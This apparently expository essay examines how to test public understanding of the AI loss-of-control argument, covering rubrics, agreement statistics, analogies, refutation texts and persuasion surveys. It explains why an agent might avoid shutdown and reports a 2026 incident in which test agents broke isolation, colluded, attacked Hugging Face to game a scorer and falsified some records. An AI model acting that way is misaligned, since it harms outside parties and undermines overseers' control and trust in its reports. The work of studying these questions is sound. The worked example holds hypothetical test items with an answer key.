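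Some AI systems now use tools and act for their users, and the people who supervise them need to know how much access to grant, when to stop a task and how to check that the work was done. Verí found no validated test of individuals that covers all of these skills. Such a test would measure whether people can keep control of a system in practice, and someone could do well on it without ever having considered why a system would resist being switched off.

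### The mental-models method

Test writers need to know what people get wrong before they can write good wrong answers. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed a way to find out, called the mental-models method, and described it in their 2002 book *Risk Communication*. (Ann Bostrom is not the philosopher Nick Bostrom.)

Researchers first draw a map of how experts think the risk arises, with arrows from causes to effects. They then interview perhaps 20 or 30 lay people, starting with an open request such as "Tell me about radon" and following up on whatever the person brings up, so that the interviewer doesn't supply ideas. Next they compare the interviews with the expert map to see which links people leave out, which they get wrong, and which of their beliefs aren't on the map. Finally, they write a questionnaire about those beliefs and give it to a larger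 sample to see how common each one is.

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. It decays within days, so a homeowner who stops more from getting in has solved the problem. Some people in the interviews thought that radon contaminated a house permanently, as they imagined long-lived nuclear waste would, which would give them little reason to test for it. Experts would probably not have thought to ask about this belief without first hearing it from the public.

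For AI, the expert map could follow the five steps of the loss-of-control argument. Existing surveys already record some of the beliefs the interviews would look for, such as that programmers write a chatbot's rules and that a machine without emotions has no motive. An expert in Field's survey suggested another, the assumption that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

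But other experts in Field's survey contradicted each other about what the misconceptions are. One thought the main mistake was believing that AI would eventually destroy humans, while another thought the biggest danger was that people dismiss catastrophic risk as impossible. For radon, researchers can use the expert map as the answer key. For AI risk, they can include what the argument claims and where critics dispute it in the key, but they can't treat the conclusion as an established fact. Lay people may also raise a good objection that the experts left off the map, which a careless researcher would record as an error.

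### Explanations scored against a rubric

Researchers can also ask people to explain the argument in their own words. A typical request is "Explain how an AI system could escape human control, according to people who worry about this." Scorers compare each answer with a rubric that lists what earns points. Guessing is unlikely to produce a correct explanation, and the answers can reveal errors that a test writer may not have thought of.

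The rubric has to define its terms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that writing on loss of control often doesn't define control or explain exactly what people would lose. It also argues that enough disruption could cause humans to lose control without AI gaining it. A scorer who takes loss of control to mean an AI takeover might give no points to a person who describes such disruption, while another scorer might give full marks.

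People who write well and have time to spare also tend to score higher on written answers. Someone who understands the argument but types one line on a phone can look as ignorant as Owen. Scorers may favor answers that match their own opinion or use familiar jargon, so they shouldn't know which message a person saw or whether the answer came before or after it. Online participants may look up the answer or ask a chatbot for it. To discourage cheating on their multiple-choice test, Markus and colleagues had participants promise not to use any aids and ran software that recorded when someone switched browser tabs.

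Rubrics for scoring people's understanding of AI risk are still mostly at the planning stage. A student at Berkeley sought funding on Manifund, a crowdfunding website, to show AI safety videos to groups of ten and have three trained raters score samples of comments and transcripts. Four experts would check the rubric first. The proposal lists inconsistent scoring among its main risks.

### Counting reasons for and against

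In *Argument Repertoire as a Reliable and Valid Measure of Opinion Quality*, Cappella, Price and Nir counted how many reasons people could give for their own opinion and for the opposite one. They developed the method during the American presidential campaign of 2000. According to the Deliberative Democracy Institute Wiki's *Argument repertoire*, the researchers asked people whether they felt favourable or unfavourable towards each main party, why, and why other people might feel the opposite. Each relevant reason earned one point. A reason was relevant if it was considered plausible in public debate, so liking some Republicans personally did not count.

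People with higher scores knew more about politics, followed the news more closely and were more likely to join online discussions, which suggests the count measures something real. Counting also takes less work than applying a detailed rubric, because scorers only have to decide whether each reason is relevant.

Counting the reasons a person can give for and against a view is best at showing whether they know that the other side has reasons at all. Owen, for example, might give one reason for his worry and none against it. The count doesn't measure whether the reasons are true, whether any evidence supports them or whether they fit together. On AI risk, someone could earn four points by listing job losses, deepfakes, electricity use and cheating in schools, none of which has anything to do with loss of control. A scorer might also count Ruth's whole argument as one reason, even though it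 is a chain in which each step depends on the one before.

### Stating the other side's view

In an ideological Turing test, people write as if they held a view they reject, and judges who hold that view try to tell their answers from genuine ones. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the test in 2011, after Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views better than conservatives could explain liberal ones. It adapts Alan Turing's suggestion to judge a machine by whether it could pass as a person in conversation.

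The imitators' success rate means little unless it is compared with that of genuine believers, whom judges also sometimes reject. If judges accept 70% of the genuine answers and 65% of the imitations, the imitators have done nearly as well as the believers. If judges accept only 20% of the imitations, the imitators are missing something that believers recognise.

A sceptic about AI risk could take the test by writing Ruth's argument, and Ruth could take it by writing Thorstad's objections. Since both are explaining a view they don't hold, neither can pass simply by agreeing with it. But judges may go by tone and vocabulary, so an imitator who has picked up a few favourite phrases might pass without understanding what they mean. Judges who worried about AI for Owen's reasons might also accept an essay about vengeful robots and reject Ruth's.

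### Transfer questions

Researchers score a transfer question, such as whether the warehouse agent has a reason to delay its replacement, by checking both the prediction and the reasoning behind it. Someone who says only that the agent "would resist" has a good chance of being right by luck, so the prediction alone doesn't show whether they used the argument.

When a test asks people to apply an argument to a new case, the case has to differ enough from the original without requiring unrelated knowledge. If an article explains why a coffee-making robot would avoid shutdown and the test asks about a tea-making robot, people can answer by swapping one word. If the test asks about a trading system with details of financial law, people may fail because they don't know the law. People who reason well may also work out the answer without learning anything from the article, so researchers need a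 comparison group that did not read it.

Realistic cases can reveal skills that general tests miss. In a US Navy robotics course, Bogart and colleagues, whose work Verí summarises, learned more about applied AI literacy from a scenario resembling the job than from general tests. The scenario measured practical competence, but the same reasoning supports using concrete cases to test understanding of the loss-of-control argument.

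### Delayed retests

A retest repeats the questions, or similar ones, after days or months. Researchers can score it by calculating how much of the original gain is left. If people score 3 before reading an article, 7 just after and 5 a month later, they have kept (5 − 3) / (7 − 3), or half, of the gain.

A test given immediately after teaching can favour a teaching method that works less well later. In a 2006 experiment by the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students read a passage and then either reread it or wrote down what they could remember. Those who reread it recalled more after five minutes (81% against 75%) but less after a week (42% against 56%). The experiment also suggests that retests are hard to interpret, because the first test may itself help people remember.

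People who return for a retest may be those who found the subject interesting, and their scores would make the material look more memorable than it was. Others will have read about AI between the tests. In a month like September 2026, when most Americans followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, that news could raise scores. Retesting the comparison group as well accounts for what people learned elsewhere, but it doesn't solve the dropout problem.

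### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher randomly assigns 400 adults to two groups of 200. One group watches a dramatic ten-minute film about an AI system that escapes its makers, and the other watches a film about coral reefs. Before and after the film, everyone says whether they agree that AI could one day escape human control, then answers five questions about why an AI might resist shutdown. Each question begins with "According to the argument" and is worth two points, with one point for a partly correct answer.

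| Question | Answer that earns 2 points | Answer that earns 0 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Why would a system with an ordinary task have a reason to avoid shutdown? | It can't finish the task once it is off, so staying on helps it finish | It is afraid of dying |
| 2. Would that reason disappear if the system had no feelings? | No, because the reason comes from having a task | Yes, because a machine without feelings has no reasons |
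| 3. A system's only aim is to translate one book, and its owner will turn it off when the book is finished. Does it have a reason to resist? | No, because it will have achieved its aim by then | Yes, because AI systems always resist |
| 4. Why might developers fail to train the problem away? | Training rewards outputs that score well, which doesn't guarantee the intended aim | They want the system to take over |
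| 5. Where could the argument fail? | Names a step and explains the weakness: a system might find staying on useful but care more about obeying | It is just science fiction |

Question 3 catches people who answer everything with alarm, and question 5 lets someone who rejects the argument earn full marks. These are the results:

| | AI film, before | AI film, after | Coral film, before | Coral film, after |
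|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree that AI could escape control | 50% | 74% | 51% | 53% |
| Average comprehension score out of 10 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

The researcher calculates the film's effect by subtracting the coral group's gain from the AI group's gain. For agreement, the effect is (74 − 50) − (53 − 51) = 22 percentage points. For comprehension, it is (3.4 − 3.0) − (3.3 − 3.1) = 0.2 points out of 10. The film changed many people's opinions but barely improved their understanding of the argument.

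The coral group's small gain shows why the subtraction is necessary. People often do a little better the second time they take a test. In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) used scenario questions to test interactive articles about AI. The average score of people who had read nothing rose from 46% to 58% on one topic.

The 0.2-point difference could also be due to chance. Suppose individual gains have a standard deviation of 2 points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then 2 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.6. The film may have had no effect on comprehension, and even a 0.6-point improvement would be small.

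A normalised gain shows how much of the possible improvement a group made:

normalised gain = (post − pre) / (maximum − pre)

For the AI film this is (3.4 − 3.0) / (10 − 3.0) = 0.06, and for the coral film it is (3.3 − 3.1) / (10 − 3.1) = 0.03. The measure makes it easier to compare groups that start from different levels. The physicist Richard Hake popularized it in 1998 with a study of introductory physics courses, in which traditional courses averaged 0.23 and courses with more active learning averaged 0.48. A ten-minute film would be expected to teach less than a physics course, but 0.06 is still low. The measure exaggerates small drops near the top of the scale. A person who falls from 9 to 8 gets −1, while one who rises from 1 to 2 gets only 0.11.

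All of these figures depend on consistent scoring. Suppose two scorers independently decide whether each of 100 answers to question 1 deserves full marks:

| | Scorer B: full marks | Scorer B: less |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer A: full marks | 20 | 12 |
| Scorer A: less | 8 | 60 |

They agree on 80 answers, which sounds good. But most answers are poor, so two scorers who mostly said "less" would often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

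kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Scorer A gives full marks to 32% of the answers and scorer B to 28%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would give full marks 0.32 × 0.28 = 9.0% of the time, and both would give less than full marks 0.68 × 0.72 = 49.0% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 58%. The scorers actually agree on 80% of the answers, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which is only moderate by a common rule of thumb. For comparison, two raters who sorted questions into categories for Markus and colleagues reached 0.72.

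The scorers would probably disagree over answers such as "It would want to keep going so it could do its job." One may have given full marks for the link to the job, while the other thought "want" showed that the person was attributing feelings to the AI. They could agree on a score, add the answer to the rubric as an example, and then score new answers. To measure their agreement on scores of 0, 1 and 2, they would use a weighted kappa, which treats a two-point disagreement as worse than a one-point one. Kappa, weighted or not, doesn't show that the rubric is right, since two scorers can make the same mistake.

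The researcher still has to rule out that the test is too hard or too crude to detect what people learned. One check is to give it to people who should do well, as Markus and colleagues did when they confirmed that people with a computer science background scored higher on AICOS. If people who can already explain the argument averaged 8 or 9 on the five questions, the test could probably have detected a real improvement, and the film would more likely be the reason scores stayed near 3.

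## How the explanation is written

A few hundred words can teach people a lot about a causal process, at least in climate science. In several of the seven studies in Ranney and Clark's *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, people read a 400-word text on how global warming works. Afterwards they could explain the process much better, but their acceptance of global warming rose only a little. The hypothetical AI film had the opposite effect, changing many opinions but teaching people almost nothing.

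Writers on AI risk have to decide whether to explain the mechanism in this way, and whether to use analogies, correct mistaken beliefs and mention objections. Much of the evidence on these choices comes from research on other subjects, and most of the research on AI measured agreement.

### Explaining the mechanism

Ranney and Clark began by asking 270 people in San Diego, most of them visitors to public parks, how global warming works according to the scientists who think it is happening. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat, and nobody described how greenhouse gases affect incoming and outgoing energy differently, which is central to the explanation. Yet 80% accepted that global warming was happening, so most people agreed with the conclusion without describing how it works.

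The explanation is short. Sunlight arrives mostly as visible light, and the Earth sends the energy back out as infrared light. Greenhouse gases let visible light through but absorb infrared, so the energy takes longer to escape. When people add more of these gases, the energy takes even longer to escape, and the Earth warms. In the 400-word text, the researchers went through these steps, gave figures for the rise in carbon dioxide and methane since 1750, explained why oxygen doesn't have the same effect, and repeated all the steps at the end.

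University students in California and Texas wrote down their own explanations, read the text and then wrote new ones. Scores for explaining the difference between incoming and outgoing light rose from 20% to 56%. Scores for explaining what greenhouse gases do rose from 27% to 63%, and for explaining why energy stays longer, from 19% to 48%. Ranney and Clark then ran two experiments online and tested people again some days later:

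| | Before | Just after | Days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 students: knowledge (0 to 9) | 3.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 (4 days) |
| 80 students: acceptance (1 to 9) | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| 38 adults: knowledge (0 to 9) | 1.9 | 4.8 | 3.9 (5.5 days) |
| 38 adults: acceptance (1 to 9) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

The students' knowledge improved by 52% of the possible amount and the adults' by 41%. Both groups moved only about 12% of the way from their initial views to full acceptance. Conservative adults moved about as much as liberal ones, although with 38 people only a large difference would have shown up.

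The longest delay before a retest was 34 days, in a study of 63 high school chemistry students who had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism. One group also estimated six climate statistics and then learned the true figures, while the other did the same with statistics on unrelated subjects. Both groups started close to zero on a four-point scale and gained about one point. At the retest, the group with the climate statistics had kept a gain of 0.8 points and the other group 0.3. Memorable facts seem to have helped the students retain the explanation.

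In these experiments, Ranney and Clark mostly compared the same people before and after reading, and no group read an unrelated text. Practice alone could hardly have raised the knowledge score from 1.9 to 4.8, but acceptance rose by only 0.3 points, and some of that may be because readers guessed what the researchers hoped for. The questions also stayed close to the text, so although people could explain the process, the experiments didn't test whether they could apply it to a new case.

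Two further experiments suggest that people can change their minds without learning the mechanism. Seven striking statistics, with no explanation of how warming works, raised acceptance from 6.4 to 6.8. Cherry-picked statistics that were true but misleading lowered students' acceptance from 6.5 to 6.2. People rated their own knowledge lower after reading either set.

### Whether the climate results carry over to AI

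The gain in knowledge would probably carry over to the loss-of-control argument, because it is also a chain of causes and most people know little about it already. An explanation doesn't have to be true for people to learn it. Chemistry students can learn how phlogiston was supposed to explain fire and then say why chemists gave up the idea.

The gain in acceptance is less likely to carry over to AI risk. Ranney and Clark think that knowing a mechanism lets people choose between conflicting claims. Someone who hears politicians and scientists contradict each other, and then learns how warming works, expects anyone who denies it to find a flaw in the mechanism or offer another one. Deniers have no other mechanism of any scientific standing. For AI risk, serious critics offer a rival account, in which systems that learn from human writing and human feedback also pick up human scruples. A reader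 who understood both accounts would still have to decide between them.

Explaining a mechanism also tells readers more about the direction of an effect than about its size. Ranney and Clark acknowledge that someone could accept the whole greenhouse explanation and still argue that the climate responds only weakly to the extra gases. Climate scientists can answer that argument with more than a century of temperature records. Much of the dispute about AI is also about degree, such as how far a system's aims would have to stray before it became dangerous, but nobody has comparable measurements to settle it.

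Length may be another obstacle. Ranney and Clark can state their mechanism in 35 words, and they expect that explaining evolution or vaccines would take many more. The loss-of-control argument has five steps, and a reader can understand the first three but still not see why developers couldn't just correct the system.

### What an analogy carries over

The psychologist Dedre Gentner argued in 1983 that a good analogy carries over the relationships between things rather than their appearance. When a teacher compares an atom to the solar system, students should learn that small things circle a heavier one at the centre, not that the nucleus is hot and yellow.

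Readers often miss how an analogy applies unless someone points it out. In a 1980 study, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when a beam strong enough to do it would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. The answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About one person in ten found it unaided. Others first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads at once. About three in ten of them solved the problem, rising to roughly three in four when the researchers hinted that the story might help. A writer who uses an analogy for AI should therefore state which part of it matches.

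The parts that don't match can mislead. Gentner and Donald Gentner found that people who pictured electricity as flowing water reasoned well about batteries, while people who pictured it as a moving crowd reasoned better about resistors. Common analogies for AI risk have similar strengths and gaps:

| Analogy | What it gets across | What it wrongly suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | A more capable group can decide another's fate without hating it | AI systems evolved to compete and spread, as animals did |
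| King Midas, who wished that all he touched would turn to gold | A literal request can differ from what the person wanted | Better wording would solve the problem |
| A salesman who games his bonus target | A measure of success can come apart from the real aim | The system is greedy, or has a life outside its job |

The chimpanzee analogy belongs to what Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, call the second species argument. One objection they list is that elephants are far more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them. AI Impacts had illustrated the argument with an orangutan that uses a stick to control juice while humans control the orangutan. An online forum reader complained that few people would recognise this use of "control" and suggested chimpanzees instead, since humans can put them in zoos or destroy their habitats even though chimpanzees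 are stronger. The chimpanzee version is easier to follow because it names something humans have actually done to the animals, but it is also more likely to make readers picture AI as a rival animal.

### Tests of AI metaphors

The FrameWorks Institute, a communications research organisation in Washington, has tested metaphors for AI on the American public, though its subject was social bias rather than loss of control. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends two metaphors drawn from sound: AI "echoes" the biases in the data it learns from, and "amplifies" them by spreading them faster and to more people. *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), its toolkit for campaigners, adds that AI "turns up the volume".

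FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes how the researchers chose their metaphors. In interviews with 50 people, they tried seven, including steroids, a telescope, a credit score and a rigged game. Later they ran three randomised experiments in which a total of 7,867 adults read either a short message or nothing. The amplifier metaphor made people more likely to reject the idea that AI is inherently objective. The echo metaphor made them more likely to accept that AI can cause harm, provided the message also mentioned who holds power in society.

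FrameWorks calls these improvements in understanding, but it measured them by how strongly people agreed with statements such as "Biased AI processes can cause harm to racial and ethnic minorities." The amplifier message contained almost the same claim in plain words, so people could have agreed with the statement because they had just read it, without using the metaphor. To isolate the metaphor's effect, the researchers would have needed to give another group the same explanation of bias without the word "amplify". The interviews are better evidence on this point, since some people explained for themselves that AI boosts bias the way an amplifier boosts sound.

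Agreement scores can also fail to reveal a mistake in the explanation, because someone can agree with a message and learn the wrong mechanism from it. In one sample message, FrameWorks Institute describes health insurers' AI that treats low past spending on health care as a sign of high risk, so that Black patients get labelled high risk and miss out on extra care. In the best-known real case, by contrast, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in 2019, the software took low spending as a sign of good health and rated Black patients as lower risk than they were, and the extra care went to patients rated high risk.

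The echo and amplifier metaphors would also explain loss of control poorly. An echo only repeats what someone has said, and an amplifier has no task to finish. These metaphors fit a system that reproduces its data, but readers who relied on them would struggle to see why an AI agent might avoid shutdown.

### Correcting a mistaken belief

One third of Americans in the Searchlight survey thought that programmers had written rules for how a chatbot writes. If a writer only describes how training works, readers may not notice that it contradicts this belief. A refutation text, as education researchers call it, states the mistaken belief, rejects it and explains what is true. Noah Schroeder and Aurelia Kucera pooled 44 comparisons in 2022 and found that people who read refutation texts scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than people who learned from other material. These were mostly tests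 of learning in science, so they are more direct evidence about comprehension than the AI polls are.

Explaining what is true matters because people hold on to a false belief when they have nothing to replace it with. In 1994, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of reports on a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, but a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers still blamed the paint and gas, though fewer did so when the reports also gave evidence of another cause, arson.

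A correction for the belief about programmers could read like this:

> Programmers write the code that runs a chatbot's training, choose the examples and decide which answers score well. Training then adjusts billions of numbers inside the system, and nobody sets those numbers by hand. Many people think programmers write the chatbot's behaviour into its code, rule by rule, but when it does something unwanted, there is usually no bad rule to find and delete. The developers have to train it again or add a safeguard, then check whether that worked.

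Without the third sentence, readers who learn that programmers don't write the rules may conclude that people have no influence on AI at all. FrameWorks Institute researchers found that people were less likely to think AI can function without humans after reading how humans choose data, test systems and interpret results. A good explanation of step one has to say both that developers shape a system in many ways and that they can't specify everything it will do.

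Correcting a misconception that makes people worry about AI can leave them reassured for a bad reason. In a pilot survey, FrameWorks Institute asked 250 people to rate nine statements about AI, read one of five short definitions, and rate the statements again. All the definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data, and one added that AI lacks awareness or consciousness. Only 21% said their understanding had changed, and the survey had no control group. But the researchers saw a clear effect in interviews and focus groups. People who had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over were apparently reassured to read that it isn't conscious.

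FrameWorks welcomed people's relief at learning that AI isn't conscious, because it wanted them to stop thinking about distant dangers and pay attention to bias. But they didn't learn the loss-of-control argument from this correction. Their fear had depended on the machine being conscious. A system can have a reason to avoid shutdown without being conscious, so learning that AI isn't conscious is no reason to drop the argument. A writer who corrects the belief that AI is conscious needs to add that the argument doesn't depend on it.

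### Four rounds of short arguments

Most people encounter arguments about AI risk in a much shorter form than 400 words. Grace and Young published ten arguments, each in two to four numbered lines, followed by up to three objections without replies. AI Impacts tested the arguments on about 570 people in the United States over four rounds, including 500 in the main round. It recruited them through Positly, a service for online studies.

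Each participant read one argument and estimated, before and after reading it, how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment. They also said what they thought of the argument and rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5.

In the main round, which left out the objections, the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The arguments differed in how far they raised estimates:

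| Effect on estimates | Arguments |
|---|---|
| Raised them most | AI gives power to people whose values others would find catastrophic; AI speeds up dangerous technologies; events move too fast for people to control |
| Raised them less | AI acts as a second dominant species; capable AI agents pursue goals that conflict with ours; people hand most decisions to AI |
| Did roughly worst | Developers don't understand how AI works inside; AI will have large impacts; AI intensifies competition; the control argument about music |
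| Did worst of all | Experts consider the risk substantial |

The loss-of-control argument is closest to the second-row argument about capable agents. The top-row arguments are mostly about people and the pace of events, which fits the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans worry about people using AI than about AI acting alone.

The order of the arguments is uncertain, though. With 500 people and eleven arguments, each argument had about 45 readers. Since 65% of people didn't change their estimates, only about 16 readers per argument did, and a few different answers could have changed the order. The expert argument may have come last because, as a reader of the survey pointed out, its text included 5% as an example of what experts believe. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, so a typical reader who moved towards the experts would have lowered their estimate.

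The way people entered their answers also affected the results. Some typed a number, some moved a slider and some pressed a button for a range. People who used the slider changed their estimates more often, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. People who used the buttons gave lower estimates from the start, possibly because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

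The ratings of how compelling the arguments were are even harder to interpret. Every argument averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5, and the one about music production ranked third. One person gave an argument a 4 and then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. People may have rated how convincing a claim was in itself, and the claim that AI will contribute to music is quite convincing. AI Impacts calls the poll small and scrappy, and warns that it had no careful analysis or error checking.

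### What happened when objections were added

The first round included Grace and Young's objections, and the results confused the researchers because people often called an argument fairly compelling and then lowered their estimates. Among those who saw objections, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 kept them the same. When the researchers removed the objections in the second and fourth rounds, estimates rose overall.

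A split of 21 to 7 would be unlikely by chance, but AI Impacts compared different rounds instead of randomly assigning people within one round, so other differences could have contributed. The objections also came last, without replies. Someone who read that AI might dominate us as we dominate other animals, and then read the objection about elephants and beetles, didn't see how a supporter would respond. One reader suggested that AI Impacts add a reply to each objection, which might cancel the effect of merely seeing that an objection exists.

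Research on other subjects supports this suggestion. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled studies that compared one-sided messages with two-sided ones, which also raise objections. Two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided messages if they answered the objections. Outside advertising, they were less persuasive if they only mentioned them. The first round at AI Impacts used messages that mentioned objections without answering them, and its result matched O'Keefe's finding.

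Including objections in an explanation may matter more once people hear from the other side. In 1953, Arthur Lumsdaine and Irving Janis reported an experiment in which high school students heard a forecast that the Soviet Union would be unable to produce atomic bombs in large numbers for at least five years. Some students heard only reasons for the forecast, while others also heard reasons against it. Both versions changed opinions by similar amounts. A week later, some students from each group heard a talk that argued the opposite. Among these students, the net share who had moved towards the forecast was 2% in the one-sided group and 61% in the two-sided group. People who read about AI risk will probably soon hear someone dismiss it, but AI Impacts measured opinions only immediately after people read the arguments.

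All these studies measured persuasion. The case for including objections is more direct when the goal is comprehension, because understanding an argument includes being able to say where it could fail, and that is hard to learn from a text without objections. The people who lowered their estimates in the first round may have learned more than those who raised theirs in the later rounds, but AI Impacts didn't test comprehension.

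### Too many new ideas at once

The forum critic who disliked the orangutan also complained that the short arguments compress too many unfamiliar ideas into too few words. The critic's main example was the argument about powerful black boxes. In one sentence, Grace and Young write that developers create AI by "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors". They add that this differs from building a system by hand, and that developers therefore don't understand the mechanisms the system ends up using. The critic expected most people to understand each word but not the sentence.

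According to the critic's rewrite, people have mostly developed technology by understanding the systems it depends on. With machine learning, a computer learns to produce certain outputs, but nobody tells it how. Developers often don't know why an AI behaves as it does, so it could easily do things they didn't expect or want. If the AI is powerful, the results could be catastrophic.

Each sentence now introduces about one new idea, and a newcomer no longer has to work out what a "random system" is. But the critic also changed the claim. Grace and Young argue that poorly understood systems are *more likely* to cause unwanted results than well-understood ones. The rewrite drops the comparison and says that unwanted behaviour could "easily" happen. One of Grace and Young's objections challenges that comparison by noting that people have long used and improved biological products without fully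 understanding them. Without the comparison, it is harder to see what that objection responds to.

The critic relied on instinct and conversations, and did not test either version. The black-box argument did badly in the survey in that it rarely raised people's estimates, but this doesn't show that they found it confusing. The critic also makes the useful suggestion of imagining how readers would summarise the argument, and a writer could go further by asking a few readers to do so.

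### One step explained badly and well

Step three of the loss-of-control argument, instrumental convergence, is easy to explain badly:

> Advanced AI agents will develop subgoals such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal. A superintelligence will resist being shut down, just as every living creature fights to survive, and will treat humanity as an obstacle.

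A better explanation of the part about shutdown takes more words:

A company gives an AI agent one job, which is to keep its electricity bill as low as possible for a year. In March, the managers decide to switch the agent off. Once it is off, it can't lower the April bill, so if it compares plans by how low they keep the bill, it will rank a plan in which it stays on higher. It doesn't need feelings to do this, and nobody has to have given it a wish to survive. An agent with a very different job, such as running a library for a year, would have the same reason to stay on, but an agent that only had to pay today's bill would no longer have that reason tonight. The agent still might not resist, because it might also have learned to let people switch it off, and that might outweigh keeping the bill low. People who worry about AI doubt that training can guarantee this, while critics think training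 is much more likely to work.

The first version contains the correct reason, that staying on is useful for almost any goal, but a newcomer has to get past four technical terms to find it. Many will remember the living creature instead, and would write on a test that the AI is afraid of dying. The second version shows the agent comparing two plans, so the reader can work out the reason, and the term "instrumental convergence" can come afterwards.

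The second version includes the library example because the claim is about agents with *different* goals, which a single example can't show. The example of the bill due today shows when the reason no longer applies. The second version also replaces "will resist" with a reason that other reasons could outweigh, and leaves out the remark about humanity as an obstacle, which belongs to a later step in the argument and needs its own support.

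The second version is about four times as long, and some readers will give up before the end. It might also persuade fewer people, since it includes an objection. To compare the two, a researcher could randomly assign people to read one of them and then ask them the questions about the warehouse agent. Readers of the second version should answer those questions better.

### Adding a real incident

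Made-up examples can lead readers to dismiss AI risk as science fiction, so a writer may want a real one. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

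Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The incident fits some of the five steps better than others:

| Step | What the incident illustrates | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers train systems and can't fully predict them | Agents did things nobody had planned | Which part of their training led to it |
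| 2. Training doesn't guarantee the intended aims | Agents pursued a passing score by cheating | That systems keep such aims outside a test |
| 3. Different aims give reasons to seek the same means | Agents sought information and help in order to get a score | That agents with very different aims would do the same, or would avoid shutdown |
| 4. Capable systems are harder to correct | Agents got around their isolation and altered some records of their actions | That people couldn't have stopped them |
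| 5. The harm could be very large | Agents broke into a real company | That the damage could be catastrophic or permanent |

The incident supports step two most strongly. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined in anyway. A sceptic could fairly answer that OpenAI had assigned them to break into software, so they took an existing job too far. It is also unclear how they came to behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs.

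It is easy to overstate how well the incident illustrates step three. The agents sought access, information and allies as means to an end, as the step describes. But they all had much the same goal, a passing score, so they don't show that agents with different goals converge. They also didn't put their own success first. Some took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks, because the results would help the others.

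The evidence on step four is mixed. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified records of what an agent had done, all on a small scale. The investigators could still reconstruct much of the attack from over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, and warn that these readers were often unreliable. The attack wound down after many of the attacking agents' runs ended, but the investigators don't know why so many ended at once. The way the attack ended therefore doesn't show whether the agents would have resisted being switched off.

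A writer also has to choose which details to repeat. When one agent found the shared message board, its reasoning included the words "OH MY GOD!" The quotation is accurate and memorable, but it can lead readers to picture excited conspirators, and Owen could add it to his film without learning why the agents acted as they did. "The agents couldn't pass the test honestly, so they broke into another company to learn how the scoring worked" is less exciting, but it gives readers a reason they can apply to other cases.

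## What articles and videos achieve

People who read an article or watch a video about AI risk usually say afterwards that they are more concerned. The main studies of this effect all measured agreement, and none tested whether people could explain why an AI system might escape human control. Someone who had only learned to name AI as a danger therefore counted the same as someone who could give the steps of the argument.

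In December 2022 and again in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, surveyed people before and after they saw media items. Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* reports a small pilot with short explanations. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three randomised experiments. Of these studies, only the randomised experiments had a comparison group that saw nothing.

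| Study | People | What they saw | What the researchers measured | Group that saw nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Observatory study | 500 in the US and the Netherlands | One article or video | Which causes of extinction people named; their estimate of the risk from AI | No |
| Observatory follow-up | 350 in the US | One news item | The same, plus concern from 0 to 10 | No |
| Wilson | 100 in the US | One of four short texts | Whether people said the text had changed their concern or their support for regulation | No |
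| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 in the US and the UK | Five headlines with opening lines | Ratings of what AI could cause, how likely it was and how much it would matter | Yes |

### The first surveys

In December 2022, the Observatory asked people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years, and only 6.9% mentioned AI before seeing any material. By April 2023, after months of news about ChatGPT, 12.3% did. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is a rise of 78%.) Participants in both studies therefore had little earlier exposure to the claim that AI could cause human extinction. Most Americans have since told pollsters that they are concerned about this, so the same articles might now affect them less, or differently.

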